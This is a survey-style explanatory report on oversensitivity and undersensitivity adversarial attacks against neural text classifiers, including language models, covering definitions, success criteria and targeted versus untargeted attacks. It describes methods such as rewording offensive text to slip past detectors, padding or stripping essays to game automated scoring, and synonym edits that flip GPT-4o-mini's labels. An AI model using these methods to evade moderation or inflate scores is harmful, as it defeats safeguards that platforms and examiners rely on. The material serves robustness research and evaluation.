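# Oversensitivity and undersensitivity attacks on neural text classifiers

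## What are oversensitivity and undersensitivity attacks?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and websites use them to catch offensive comments. Many of today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn patterns from a large set of examples labelled by people instead of following hand-written rules.

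Those regularities rarely match human judgement exactly, and an attacker can exploit the mismatch in two opposite ways, sometimes against the same classifier. An oversensitivity attack makes a small edit that keeps the correct label, and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. An undersensitivity attack makes an edit that changes the correct label or removes the grounds for it, and succeeds if the classifier's answer stays the same.

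### How a classifier arrives at a label

A network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into words or fragments of words and replaces each with a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists in turn, and the last layer produces a probability for every label. A sentiment classifier, which sorts texts by the attitude they express, might give "The film was good" a probability of 0.94 for positive and 0.06 for negative. The label with the highest probability is the model's prediction, written f(x) for a text x. An edit that lowers the 0.94 to 0.55 changes the probabilities, but the prediction is still positive.

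The correct label for a text x, written O(x), is the label a competent human reader would give the text in its current form. O stands for "oracle", the usual word in this literature for a judge whose verdict counts as the truth. If someone inserts "not" into a review, the correct label is the one that fits the edited review. Datasets hold only the label for the original, so anyone who edits a text must either ask people to label the new version or assume a label for it.

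A perturbation is any change that turns an original text x into an altered text x'. It can be a single mistyped letter, a swapped word, an extra sentence at the end, or the deletion of most of the text.

### Two edits to a film review

*HotFlip* (2017) presents a method for finding damaging edits to a text and reports a case of oversensitivity. In a review that was very negative overall, the method replaced "good" with "terrific", which flipped the sentiment classifier's prediction. The two words are near-synonyms, and a human reader finds the same complaint in both versions.

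Undersensitivity is the opposite failure. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was not good" changes the correct label from positive to negative, so an undersensitivity attack succeeds if the classifier still predicts positive. *FLUKE* (2025), a framework that tests models with linguistically motivated edits, found that both older pretrained models and large language models were unreliable under negation when judging the sentiment of film reviews.

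The two attacks differ in how the edit affects the correct label, not in the size of the edit, since each of these edits changes only one word. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) mistakenly uses the change from "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible" to illustrate attacks that preserve the overall meaning. That change reverses the meaning, so a classifier that changes its prediction in response is behaving correctly, and the edit could only be used in an undersensitivity attack.

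*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to show how one network can be both oversensitive and undersensitive. The true label of each data point depends on features A and B, but the network has learned to use A and C. These happen to classify every training example correctly, so training accuracy reveals neither fault. The network is oversensitive to C, a feature it does not need, so moving a point along C can change the prediction even though the true label stays the same. It is also undersensitive to B, which it needs but does not use, so the prediction stays the same when a move along B changes the true label. In a film review, C might be the presence of a gushing adjective and B the word "not".

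### What each attacker wants

In an oversensitivity attack, the attacker tries to change the label a classifier gives a text while preserving the text's meaning. The most obvious motive is to get past a filter. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes rewording an offensive text so that a detection system classifies it as non-offensive but it means the same to readers. An edit that spoils the insult would defeat the purpose, so this attacker has good reason to keep the changes small.

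An undersensitivity attack changes a text's message while preserving the label the classifier gives it. Test candidates have a motive to attack automatic essay scoring systems. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) reports that states and language testing agencies use these systems to evaluate millions of candidates, with college places and visas at stake. When the researchers deleted the 40 percent of words that contributed least to an essay's score, the scores from one of the models changed by less than 1 percent, though the remaining text was often ungrammatical. A candidate who knew which words affected the score could therefore submit incoherent text and receive the mark for a proper essay.

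Real cheating would probably mix the two. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that longer responses tended to score higher even when they were factually wrong and full of unrelated content. If padding leaves an essay no better and its score goes up, the prediction has changed without cause, which is oversensitivity. Singla and colleagues could also shift a predicted score by 50 percentage points by adding three words to an essay of 350. (A score is a number and not a label from a list, but the logic carries over.)

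The filter can also fail in the other direction. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tried undersensitivity attacks on a toxic-comment detector and found that adding toxic words succeeded almost every time. An attacker who starts from a harmless comment and makes it toxic may therefore end up with the same post as one who starts from a toxic comment and disguises it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, make the general point that a misclassified input can belong to either type, depending on which original it is compared with. Both names describe a relation between an original and an altered text, so the altered text alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

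Most people who run these attacks in the published literature are researchers looking for weaknesses. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts on which the attack has its intended effect. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library for attacking language models, gives a typical oversensitivity run on 200 film reviews. The classifier initially labelled 157 of them correctly. Small character edits changed the prediction on 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5 percent. The edits altered an average of about 15 percent of the words, or roughly three words per text, as the texts averaged 19 words.

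Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how changing any word would affect the probabilities. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and usually submits texts to see the model's output, which may be the full set of probabilities or only the winning label. A spammer or an exam candidate will normally have only black-box access. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, describe how an attacker can get around this limit by training a substitute model on the hidden model's outputs and then attacking the substitute with full access.

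### Where the distinction came from

Research on such attacks began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers named such inputs adversarial examples. In the standard illustration, a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds a little noise. Researchers could assume that the correct label stayed the same, because people could not see the change.

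Unlike images, two different sentences can always be told apart, according to TextAttack, and a one-word difference may be trivial or may reverse the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017) centre *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* on this contrast. They argue that image models are overly sensitive because they treat two versions of the same thing as different, while models that answer questions about a passage are overly stable because they treat sentences with different meanings as the same.

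Jia and Liang's own attack shows how easily the terms can be confused. One passage named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen models, sentences of this kind cut the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 75 to 36 percent. Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability, since the model could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. That is a reasonable diagnosis of the cause, but by outcome this is an oversensitivity attack, because the prediction changed while the correct answer stayed the same.

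In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue systems for each failure separately. They divided edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change", according to whether a sound system's reply should change. Dropping "the" from "Ben ate the carrot" is a Should-Not-Change edit. Turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee" is a Should-Change edit, because a system that responds the same way to both has failed to account for the negation.

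In the same year, two groups studied the neglected half of the problem in image classifiers. Tang and colleagues built attacks that changed what a picture showed without changing the classifier's label, and Jacobsen and colleagues traced such failures to what they called excessive invariance. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini et al., 2020) then brought the term "undersensitivity attack" to reading comprehension. These attacks alter a question so that the passage no longer answers it, but the model still gives its old answer, with even more confidence.

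### Rival names

Later work added more terms. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used the terms "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based" examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Chen and colleagues thought the existing terms were confusing and proposed "fickle" for examples on which the model changes its output too easily and "obstinate" for those on which it fails to change its output when it should.

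| Used by | Correct label kept, prediction changes | Correct label changes, prediction kept |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and Bansal | over-sensitivity | over-stability |
| Tang and colleagues | Type II attack | Type I attack |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | perturbation-based example | invariance-based example |
| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity-based example | invariance-based example |
| Welbl and colleagues | oversensitivity | undersensitivity |
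| Chen and colleagues | fickle example | obstinate example |

The papers in these columns disagree somewhat about the size of the edit. Singla and colleagues define overstability as large changes to an essay barely moving its score, and Tang and colleagues also mean significant changes. For Tramèr and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues, the edit is minimal but changes the correct label. From here on, this report uses "oversensitivity attack" and "undersensitivity attack" as names for the two columns, and an undersensitivity attack may change a single decisive word or rewrite the whole text.

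Researchers have studied oversensitivity far more than undersensitivity. Welbl and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both say this about work on language, and some standard definitions leave out undersensitivity. For example, Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial example in an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, as a slightly altered input whose output differs from the original output. This definition excludes a text that should have changed the output but did not. Essay scoring is an exception, since Singla and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on overstability in that field and little on oversensitivity.

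Tang and colleagues argue against testing a classifier for only oversensitivity or only undersensitivity. For example, a classifier that labels every text "positive" is useless, but it is immune to every oversensitivity attack because its answer never changes.

Undersensitivity has persisted as models have grown. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave current language models questions and their negated counterparts, and the models changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) removed 90 percent of the text of programming problems and found that code from six leading models still passed the original tests 85 percent of the time. This second result is harder to interpret because the problems came from LeetCode, a well-known collection of programming exercises, and a human expert might also recognise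 a familiar exercise from a fragment. Whether the models should have stopped answering depends on how much of the problem a competent reader could work out from the remaining text.

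## When does each attack count as a success?

An altered text x' fools a classifier when the prediction f(x') differs from the correct label O(x'). Attackers usually start from a text x that the model classifies correctly (f(x) = O(x)), and the edit can then cause an error in more than one way.

If an edit to a correctly classified text changes only the prediction, the error is one of oversensitivity, and if it changes only the correct label, the error is one of undersensitivity. If it changes neither, the model is still right. If it changes both, the model is right only when the new prediction matches the new label. In a task with labels A, B and C, for example, an edit may change the correct label from A to B while the prediction changes from A to C. This error, which requires at least three labels, belongs to neither family because the model responded to a real change but predicted the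 wrong label.

Tramèr and colleagues note that the general criterion is hard to use because it relies on the oracle's label for a text the attack has just produced.

### Three conditions for each attack

Chen and colleagues divide the general criterion into two sets of three conditions, both for a text that the model first classified correctly.

| | Oversensitivity attack | Undersensitivity attack |
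|---|---|---|
| Allowed edit | x' is in the set S | x' is in the set A |
| Prediction | f(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') = f(x) |
| Correct label | O(x') = O(x) | O(x') ≠ O(x) |

The sets S and A contain the altered texts that the attacker may use. For Chen and colleagues, S holds every version of the text in which near-synonyms replace some of the words, with no limit on how many. A holds versions in which an antonym replaces a single word. (A targeted attack would also specify which wrong label the model must give.)

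Their worked example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts." The hypothesis is "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters." The model correctly predicted entailment with a probability of 99.3 percent.

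The oversensitivity attack changed "employers" to "employer" in the premise and "continued" to "incessant" in the hypothesis, and the model switched to neutral at 94.7 percent. "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles" is ungrammatical, but a reader can guess the intended meaning, which the premise still entails, so the correct label is still entailment. The undersensitivity attack changed only "Employers" in the hypothesis to "employee", and the model still predicted entailment, at 99.5 percent. The correct label is now neutral, because a statement about employers leaves open whether any employee drives.

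Software can check whether an edit is allowed and what the model predicts, but it cannot check the correct label. Chen and colleagues assume that synonyms keep the label and antonyms change it, and they give counterexamples to both assumptions. Replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning, although the words are synonyms in other contexts. An antonym can also leave the label unchanged. In their example, the premise begins with "the weather is great" and then suggests going out for fun, which entails "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" alters the meaning of the premise but not the label, because the suggestion to go out remains. A model that changed its prediction after that edit would be oversensitive, even though the attacker had used an antonym.

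### How confident must the model be?

Under Chen and colleagues' conditions, only the winning label matters. Welbl and colleagues set a stricter test for undersensitivity in reading comprehension. If ŷ is the model's answer to the original question, the attack succeeds only if

P(ŷ | x') > P(ŷ | x),

so the model must give its old answer with a higher probability than before. One passage described how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98 percent. When the question was about Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99 percent.

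The inequality excludes cases in which the model keeps its answer but becomes less confident in it. Chen and colleagues would count a fall from 98 to 60 percent as a success because the prediction stays the same. But the fall would also show that the edit had affected the model, just not enough to change the answer. If confidence rises, the unchanged answer can't be explained this way.

The stricter test may also favour confident models. If a model gives its original answer a probability of 99.9 percent, an attack has almost no room to raise it. Welbl and colleagues found that the questions they attacked successfully had an average original probability of 72.9 percent, against 83.8 percent for those where the attack failed. They describe vulnerability as inversely related to the model's original probability, but the test itself could account for part of the gap.

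*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) applies a comparable filter to oversensitivity, counting a changed prediction only if the model's confidence in it reaches 70 percent. This excludes texts on which the model was nearly undecided and a trivial edit moved its confidence from 51 to 49 percent. The employers example passes both tests.

### Distortion and the correct label

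Many definitions of an adversarial example limit the size of the edit and set no condition on the correct label. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes the basic task as finding the closest x' to x that the model labels differently. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) requires a changed prediction and a distance G(x, x') of at most a threshold ε. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) uses the same limit to measure whether an edit has preserved the meaning.

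This substitution assumes that a small edit preserves the meaning and that preserving the meaning preserves the label. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) says the second assumption "mostly" holds. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, counts an attack as a success if the edited sentence keeps its original meaning and the model misclassifies it, with no limit on the size of the edit.

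The size of an edit also depends on how it is measured. The simplest measure is the share of words changed. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) cites one attack that changed 10 percent of words, which its creators presented as far fewer than earlier attacks changed, and another that changed 4 percent. For spelling changes, researchers often use edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced. Other researchers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

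These measures can give different answers about which of two edits is larger. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from film reviews. Adding the meaningless pair "fiorentino brio" to a seven-word review produced an embedding distance of 0.00, while replacing "dumb" with "ineffective" in a thirteen-word review produced a distance of 0.13. The first edit was larger by word count but smaller by embedding distance. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a detector trained to recognise easily attacked texts failed on attack methods it had not seen, and attributes this to the methods' inconsistent definitions of an imperceptible edit.

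A better distance measure probably won't remove the need to judge whether an edit changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places label-keeping edits closer than label-changing ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance would let one classify any input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The employers example illustrates the problem, since a two-word edit kept the label and a one-word edit changed it.

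How much the text changed and whether its correct label changed are therefore separate questions, and together they give four cases.

| | Correct label kept | Correct label changed, or its grounds removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small distortion | "Continued" becomes "incessant". The attack succeeds if the prediction changes: oversensitivity. | "Employers" becomes "employee". The attack succeeds if the prediction stays: undersensitivity. |
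| Heavy distortion | A review reads "Th3 m0v1e w4s f4nt4st1c". The attack succeeds if the prediction changes: oversensitivity with the size limit lifted. | Deletions reduce a review to "the was and it". The attack succeeds if the prediction stays: undersensitivity. |

The respelled review is an example of heavy but readable distortion. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists number-for-letter spelling among the known ways of altering words. It separates an attack's goal from its constraints, and an attacker may or may not adopt the constraint that the text must not look suspicious. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter may not care how odd it looks, so long as people can read it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) formally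 supports this grouping. It defines what amounts to an oversensitivity attack as one that changes the output while the correct label stays the same, and an attack with a size limit is a special case of this definition.

Removing the limit on the size of the change causes more problems for undersensitivity attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limit could pick an input of another class that the model already misclassifies. Any negative review that a classifier mistakes for positive would then count as an "altered version" of any positive review. An undersensitivity attack therefore needs a rule that relates x' to x, even if the rule permits large changes.

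Text stripped of its meaning belongs with undersensitivity because nothing in it supports the old label, but Tramèr and colleagues exclude such inputs. Their oracle can assign an input to a "garbage class", and their definition requires the altered input to have a real label that differs from the original one. This caution is reasonable because a classifier that can only output "positive" or "negative" must give every meaningless text a label that the text doesn't support. Welbl and colleagues likewise consider it unclear what a model should do with unnatural text, so they use well-formed questions and models that can mark a question as unanswerable. If a classifier lacks that option, its confidence in the old label is more informative than the label itself.

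### Definitions based on distortion alone

Some researchers define the two failures by comparing the size of the edit with the size of the model's response. For essay scoring, Singla and colleagues define overstability as a small response to a large edit and oversensitivity as a large response to a small edit.

Judging success by the size of the change suits essay scoring in some respects. Scores lie on a scale, and changing a single word would rarely justify a different one. There is also no correct score ready for each altered essay, and a large change to the content will often deserve a different score. Singla and colleagues also asked people whether the scores for the original and modified essays were right. This matters because the percentage of words deleted does not determine how many marks an essay should lose. After they deleted 40 percent of the words, for example, one passage still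 contained the clumsy but intelligible sentence "A time that I was patient was last year at cheer competition."

Henderson and colleagues turn the comparison into a number, which they call adversarial gain:

gain = (distance between the outputs) / (distance between the inputs).

This criterion is meant partly for tasks such as translation and summarising, where the correct output for an altered text is often unknown or ambiguous. The edit can be any size, provided that the output changes disproportionately more. As a baseline, pairs of ordinary film reviews averaged 0.018 label changes per differing word. For attacked reviews the figure was 0.241, about thirteen times as high.

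Gain can also help show when a change in a model's prediction was justified. Adding "cram cheesy" to "ranks among willams' best screen work" changed the prediction, but the extra words may have made the review less favourable. The edit scored 1.34 on a version of gain based on embeddings and probabilities, not far above the ordinary level of 0.85. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that a high gain alone does not prove that the model made a mistake.

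The measure works less well for undersensitivity, because a gain that counts label changes is zero whenever the prediction stays the same. It is zero when "employee" replaces "Employers", and it would also be zero for a harmless edit that the model was right to ignore. Singla and colleagues' definitions have trouble with text that is heavily distorted but still readable. If a classifier still labels the respelled film review as positive, its output has barely changed after a large change in the input, which looks like overstability even though the classifier is right. If it switches to negative, both input and output have changed a lot, so the error fits neither definition. Conditions on the correct label handle all of these cases, but someone has to supply that label.

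### A hard case: distracting sentences

The attack by Jia and Liang with the added sentence about Jeff Dean tests these criteria, because they blamed overstability for a changed prediction. They wrote rules that build each distracting sentence from the question itself. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the method works as follows:

1. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
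2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

The full attack, AddSent, tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds one approved sentence at random without consulting the model. AddAny ignores grammar and searches common words and words from the question for ten that worsen the model's answer most. AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

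Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on four models. The average F1 score fell from about 76 percent to 31 with AddSent, 43 with AddOneSent, 46 with AddCommon and 7 with AddAny. Human readers scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The larger human drop is partly an artefact, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, which gives people several chances to slip. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent examples that had misled one model, and in only one did the added sentence conflict with the right answer. (The rules had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".)

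These checks support treating the attack as one of oversensitivity, and Welbl and colleagues also list it among those that preserve meaning.

Jia and Liang diagnose undersensitivity by comparing the sentence that answers the question with an added sentence that merely resembles it. One such pair is "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". In 96.6 percent of the failures, the models took their answer from the added sentence, which fits this diagnosis. The same error counts as oversensitivity when one instead compares the passage before and after the edit.

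Training experiments also give the diagnosis some support. To defend against undersensitivity, Welbl and colleagues trained a model on altered questions that the passage could not answer, and its F1 score on AddSent examples rose from 66.0 to 70.3. The gain is modest, but this training would not obviously have helped a purely oversensitive model. Jia and Liang trained a model on their own distracting sentences and raised its AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used new fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage, the score was only 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers, so it resisted the original attack but kept the underlying weakness. Because these criteria classify attacks by outcome, neither success nor failure identifies a cause.

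### Why success rates are hard to compare

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that attacks on language models lacked a shared definition of success, which made them difficult to compare. The arithmetic alone can produce different rates from the same experiment. Raina and colleagues report that a classifier of film reviews had an accuracy of 88.96 percent, which fell to 17.82 percent under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words. Three figures could describe this result:

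| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Newly misclassified texts as a share of all texts | 71 percent |
| Newly misclassified texts as a share of those first classified correctly | 80 percent |
| All misclassified texts after the attack, as a share of all texts | 82 percent |

The middle figure is the usual attack success rate. The last one also counts mistakes that the model made before the attack. The gap between them grows as the model's original accuracy falls. An attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy from 60 percent to 30 percent has a success rate of 50 percent, but the classifier's error rate is then 70 percent. Jia and Liang report average F1 instead of a success rate. Their average covers every sampled question, including those the model first answered wrongly and those for which no distracting sentence survived.

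Welbl and colleagues use yet another denominator, which is the number of questions that the model first answered, rightly or wrongly, instead of saying there was no answer. Their success rate is the share of those questions for which the search finds at least one successful edit. This rate depends on how long the search runs, so a low rate can mean either a robust model or a short search. When they swapped words for others of the same grammatical type, they succeeded on more than 60 percent of questions with at most 160 trial edits per question, and on 95 percent when they allowed more.

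Success rates also depend on how much each attack is allowed to edit. Chen and colleagues let their synonym attack change every word but their antonym attack change only one. They also exclude neutral pairs from the antonym tests on NLI, because an antonym might not change a neutral label. Since the attacks use different texts and rules, a higher success rate for one would not show that the corresponding weakness is more common.

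Tramèr and colleagues, working with images of handwritten digits, count an undersensitivity attack as successful if more than 70 percent of human judges agree on a new label for the altered image. One of their automated attacks changed the correct label in 55 percent of cases, and this success rate does not measure whether a classifier kept its old prediction. For most attacks on text, software checks the model's prediction but the edit's effect on the correct label is only assumed, so the success count can include edits that did not have that effect. When Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 word swaps that had counted as successful, only 51 had produced a well-formed question that called for a different answer or none.

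## Why do targeted and untargeted attacks become the same with two classes?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. With two classes, each input has only one wrong label, so both attacks have the same goal. For example, a spam filter can misclassify a spam message only by labeling it as not spam, which is also the only label a targeted attack could choose.

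For an oversensitivity attack on a text whose correct label is y, the conditions on the prediction are:

- untargeted: f(x') ≠ y
- targeted at t: f(x') = t, where t is a wrong label

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) gives the same two conditions for image classifiers. A targeted attack might require the model to label a cat as a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label except "cat".

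An attacker also needs a way to tell whether an edit that has not yet succeeded has made progress, and a loss function provides one. The usual loss for a label is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. As Roth and colleagues explain, an untargeted attack typically tries to raise the loss on the correct label, and a targeted attack tries to lower the loss on the target label t.

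### An example with four labels

Suppose a news classifier sorts stories into World, Sport, Business and Sci/Tech. The table gives invented probabilities for a World story and three edited versions that a reader would still file under World.

| | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Sport | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Business | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
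| Sci/Tech | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Prediction | World | Business | Sci/Tech | World |

Edit 1 changes the prediction to Business, so it succeeds as an untargeted attack and as an attack targeted at Business. It fails as an attack targeted at Sci/Tech because it lowers the loss on Sci/Tech from 2.30 to 1.97, which is not enough to make Sci/Tech the predicted class.

The two goals can also favour different edits. An untargeted attacker who compared edits 1 and 2 by the loss on the correct label, World, would pick edit 1, because it leaves World with the lower probability. An attacker targeting Sci/Tech would pick edit 2. With four labels, a higher loss on the correct label does not guarantee success. Edit 3 lowers the probability of World further than either of the others but still fails, because the other three labels each end up at 0.22 and none overtakes World.

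A prediction is wrong exactly when it equals one of the wrong labels:

f(x') ≠ y if and only if f(x') = t for some t ≠ y.

An edit therefore succeeds in an untargeted attack if and only if it succeeds for at least one target. If attackers could try every allowed edit, the untargeted success rate would be at least as high as the rate for the easiest target and no higher than the sum of the rates for all targets. Roth and colleagues explain that a targeted attack moves toward the decision boundary of a specific label, where the model switches to that label, while an untargeted attack moves toward the nearest decision boundary.

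### Targeted attacks on four-label classifiers

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, tested both goals on models that sort texts into four classes. They used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word contributes to each label by observing how the output changes when the word is removed or altered. To move texts from label A to label B, they computed for each word w

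ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w),

where S_A(w) and S_B(w) are the word's contributions to the two labels. The attack starts with the words that have the highest ΔS, since these support A much more than B, and either replaces them with synonyms or deletes letters from them.

In one example, a news story described a court-appointed panel that wanted more money for New York City's schools. The word "state" contributed 0.021 to World and −0.019 to Business, a difference of 0.04. When the attack replaced it with "commonwealth", GPT-4o-mini changed its prediction from World to Business. A reader might be unsure which category fits a story about school budgets, which may have made the prediction easier to change.

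Most texts were harder to attack. On a collection of English news stories, the untargeted synonym attack, which counts any wrong label as a success, succeeded on 2.27 percent of texts against BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained for the task. The rate was 7.44 percent against OpenChat, an open-source chat model, and 7.65 percent against GPT-4o-mini. The next table shows how often the synonym attack moved stories from one class, A, to each of the other classes.

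| Model | Attack | A to B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | untargeted | 0.94% | 0.76% | 0.53% |
| BERT | targeted | 2.28% | 2.34% | 2.40% |
| OpenChat | untargeted | 3.74% | 2.87% | 1.35% |
| OpenChat | targeted | 2.75% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | untargeted | 3.16% | 3.22% | 1.17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | targeted | 3.10% | 3.04% | 2.98% |

Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are more effective than untargeted ones. This seems to contradict the union rule because their untargeted rows appear to divide the successes of a single untargeted attack by the wrong label it produced. For GPT-4o-mini, the three untargeted figures add up to 7.55 percent, close to the overall rate of 7.65 percent. An attacker who accepted any wrong label therefore succeeded more than twice as often as one who insisted on a particular label.

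For the chat models, steering helped most when the target was D, the label that unsteered attacks reached least often. Steering toward B was counterproductive. Unsteered attacks on the chat models often ended up at B, which fits poorly with Gniewkowski and colleagues' suggestion that A and B are strongly separated. Against BERT, each targeted attack succeeded about as often as the untargeted attack did for all three labels combined. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted search must have missed some edits that would have worked.

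The researchers also attacked classifiers of Polish Wikipedia articles. Against BERT, deleting letters moved an average of 7.41 percent of class A articles to the chosen label, compared with 0.74 percent for the unsteered attack. The two chat models rarely changed their predictions. But the test set had only 358 articles in four roughly equal classes, so a single article accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of its class.

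Results for one starting class may not hold for others. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a theoretical study that is not specific to text, therefore defines three measures of targeted risk. The first covers one pair of starting and target labels, the second averages over all starting labels for one target, and the third averages over all pairs. With K labels there are K(K − 1) such pairs, so a four-label news classifier has twelve and a spam filter has two.

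### Two classes leave one wrong label

Suppose there are only two labels, y and t, and y is correct. Any prediction other than y must be t, so the same edits satisfy the untargeted condition f(x') ≠ y and the targeted condition f(x') = t. There is also only one decision boundary, so the nearest boundary is the one that leads to the target.

The two losses also rank any list of candidate edits in the same order. If p is the probability of the correct label, the wrong label has probability 1 − p. An untargeted attack raises −ln p and a targeted attack lowers −ln(1 − p), and lowering p does both. For example, if one edit leaves p at 0.70 and another leaves it at 0.55, the second has the higher untargeted loss (0.60 against 0.36) and the lower targeted loss (0.80 against 1.20).

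The problem with edit 3 also disappears with two labels. An attack then succeeds once p drops below 0.5, so if any edit on a list succeeds, the edit with the lowest p does too.

White-box attackers often use gradients, which show how quickly a quantity changes as each number in the input changes. Let g be the gradient of p. The directions in which the two attacks try to move are then:

- untargeted: −g / p
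- targeted: −g / (1 − p)

The untargeted and targeted gradients are both positive multiples of −g, so they point in the same direction but differ in size. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.94, the untargeted gradient is 1.06 times the size of g and the targeted one is 16.7 times the size of g. The two gradients are equal when that probability is 0.5.

The difference in gradient size does not matter to an attacker who only ranks words by their gradients. It can matter to one who weighs the loss against a penalty for distortion, because a larger gradient has more influence relative to the penalty. It can also matter when searching for a single edit that works on many texts, because the two losses give different weight to the texts on which the model is most confident.

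Descriptions of attacks on two-class models often mix the terms "targeted" and "untargeted", which does no harm. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) calls its method untargeted, but the method favours edits that lower the original label's probability and raise the target label's. On the paper's two-class tasks, lowering the first probability always raises the second.

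The proof assumes that the classifier can return only two answers. A chat model asked to reply "toxic" or "harmless" might refuse or write something else. If the researcher counts that reply as an error, an untargeted attack on a toxic comment has succeeded even though an attack targeted at "harmless" has failed.

### What a target means for undersensitivity

The target is less obvious in an undersensitivity attack, where the prediction stays the same. It could be the label that the model keeps. The model's first prediction fixes this label, so the attacker can choose it only by choosing which texts to edit. For example, an attacker who wants a toxic comment to pass as harmless would start from comments that the detector already labels harmless.

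The attacker could instead choose the new correct label. For example, the attacker might rewrite a World story as a Sport story, and the attack would succeed if the model still predicted World. In an untargeted version, the attacker could rewrite the story into any of the other three classes.

With two classes this second choice disappears, because a review that is no longer positive must be negative. The losses also become the same, because keeping the probability of the old label high means keeping the probability of the new correct label low. With four labels these are different aims. If the model predicts Business for the rewritten Sport story, the probability of Sport may be low, but the model has not kept its old prediction.

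This argument applies only to texts whose correct label is still one of the two. Deleting most of a review may leave nothing that supports either label, so even with two classes an attacker can choose between reversing the meaning and destroying it.

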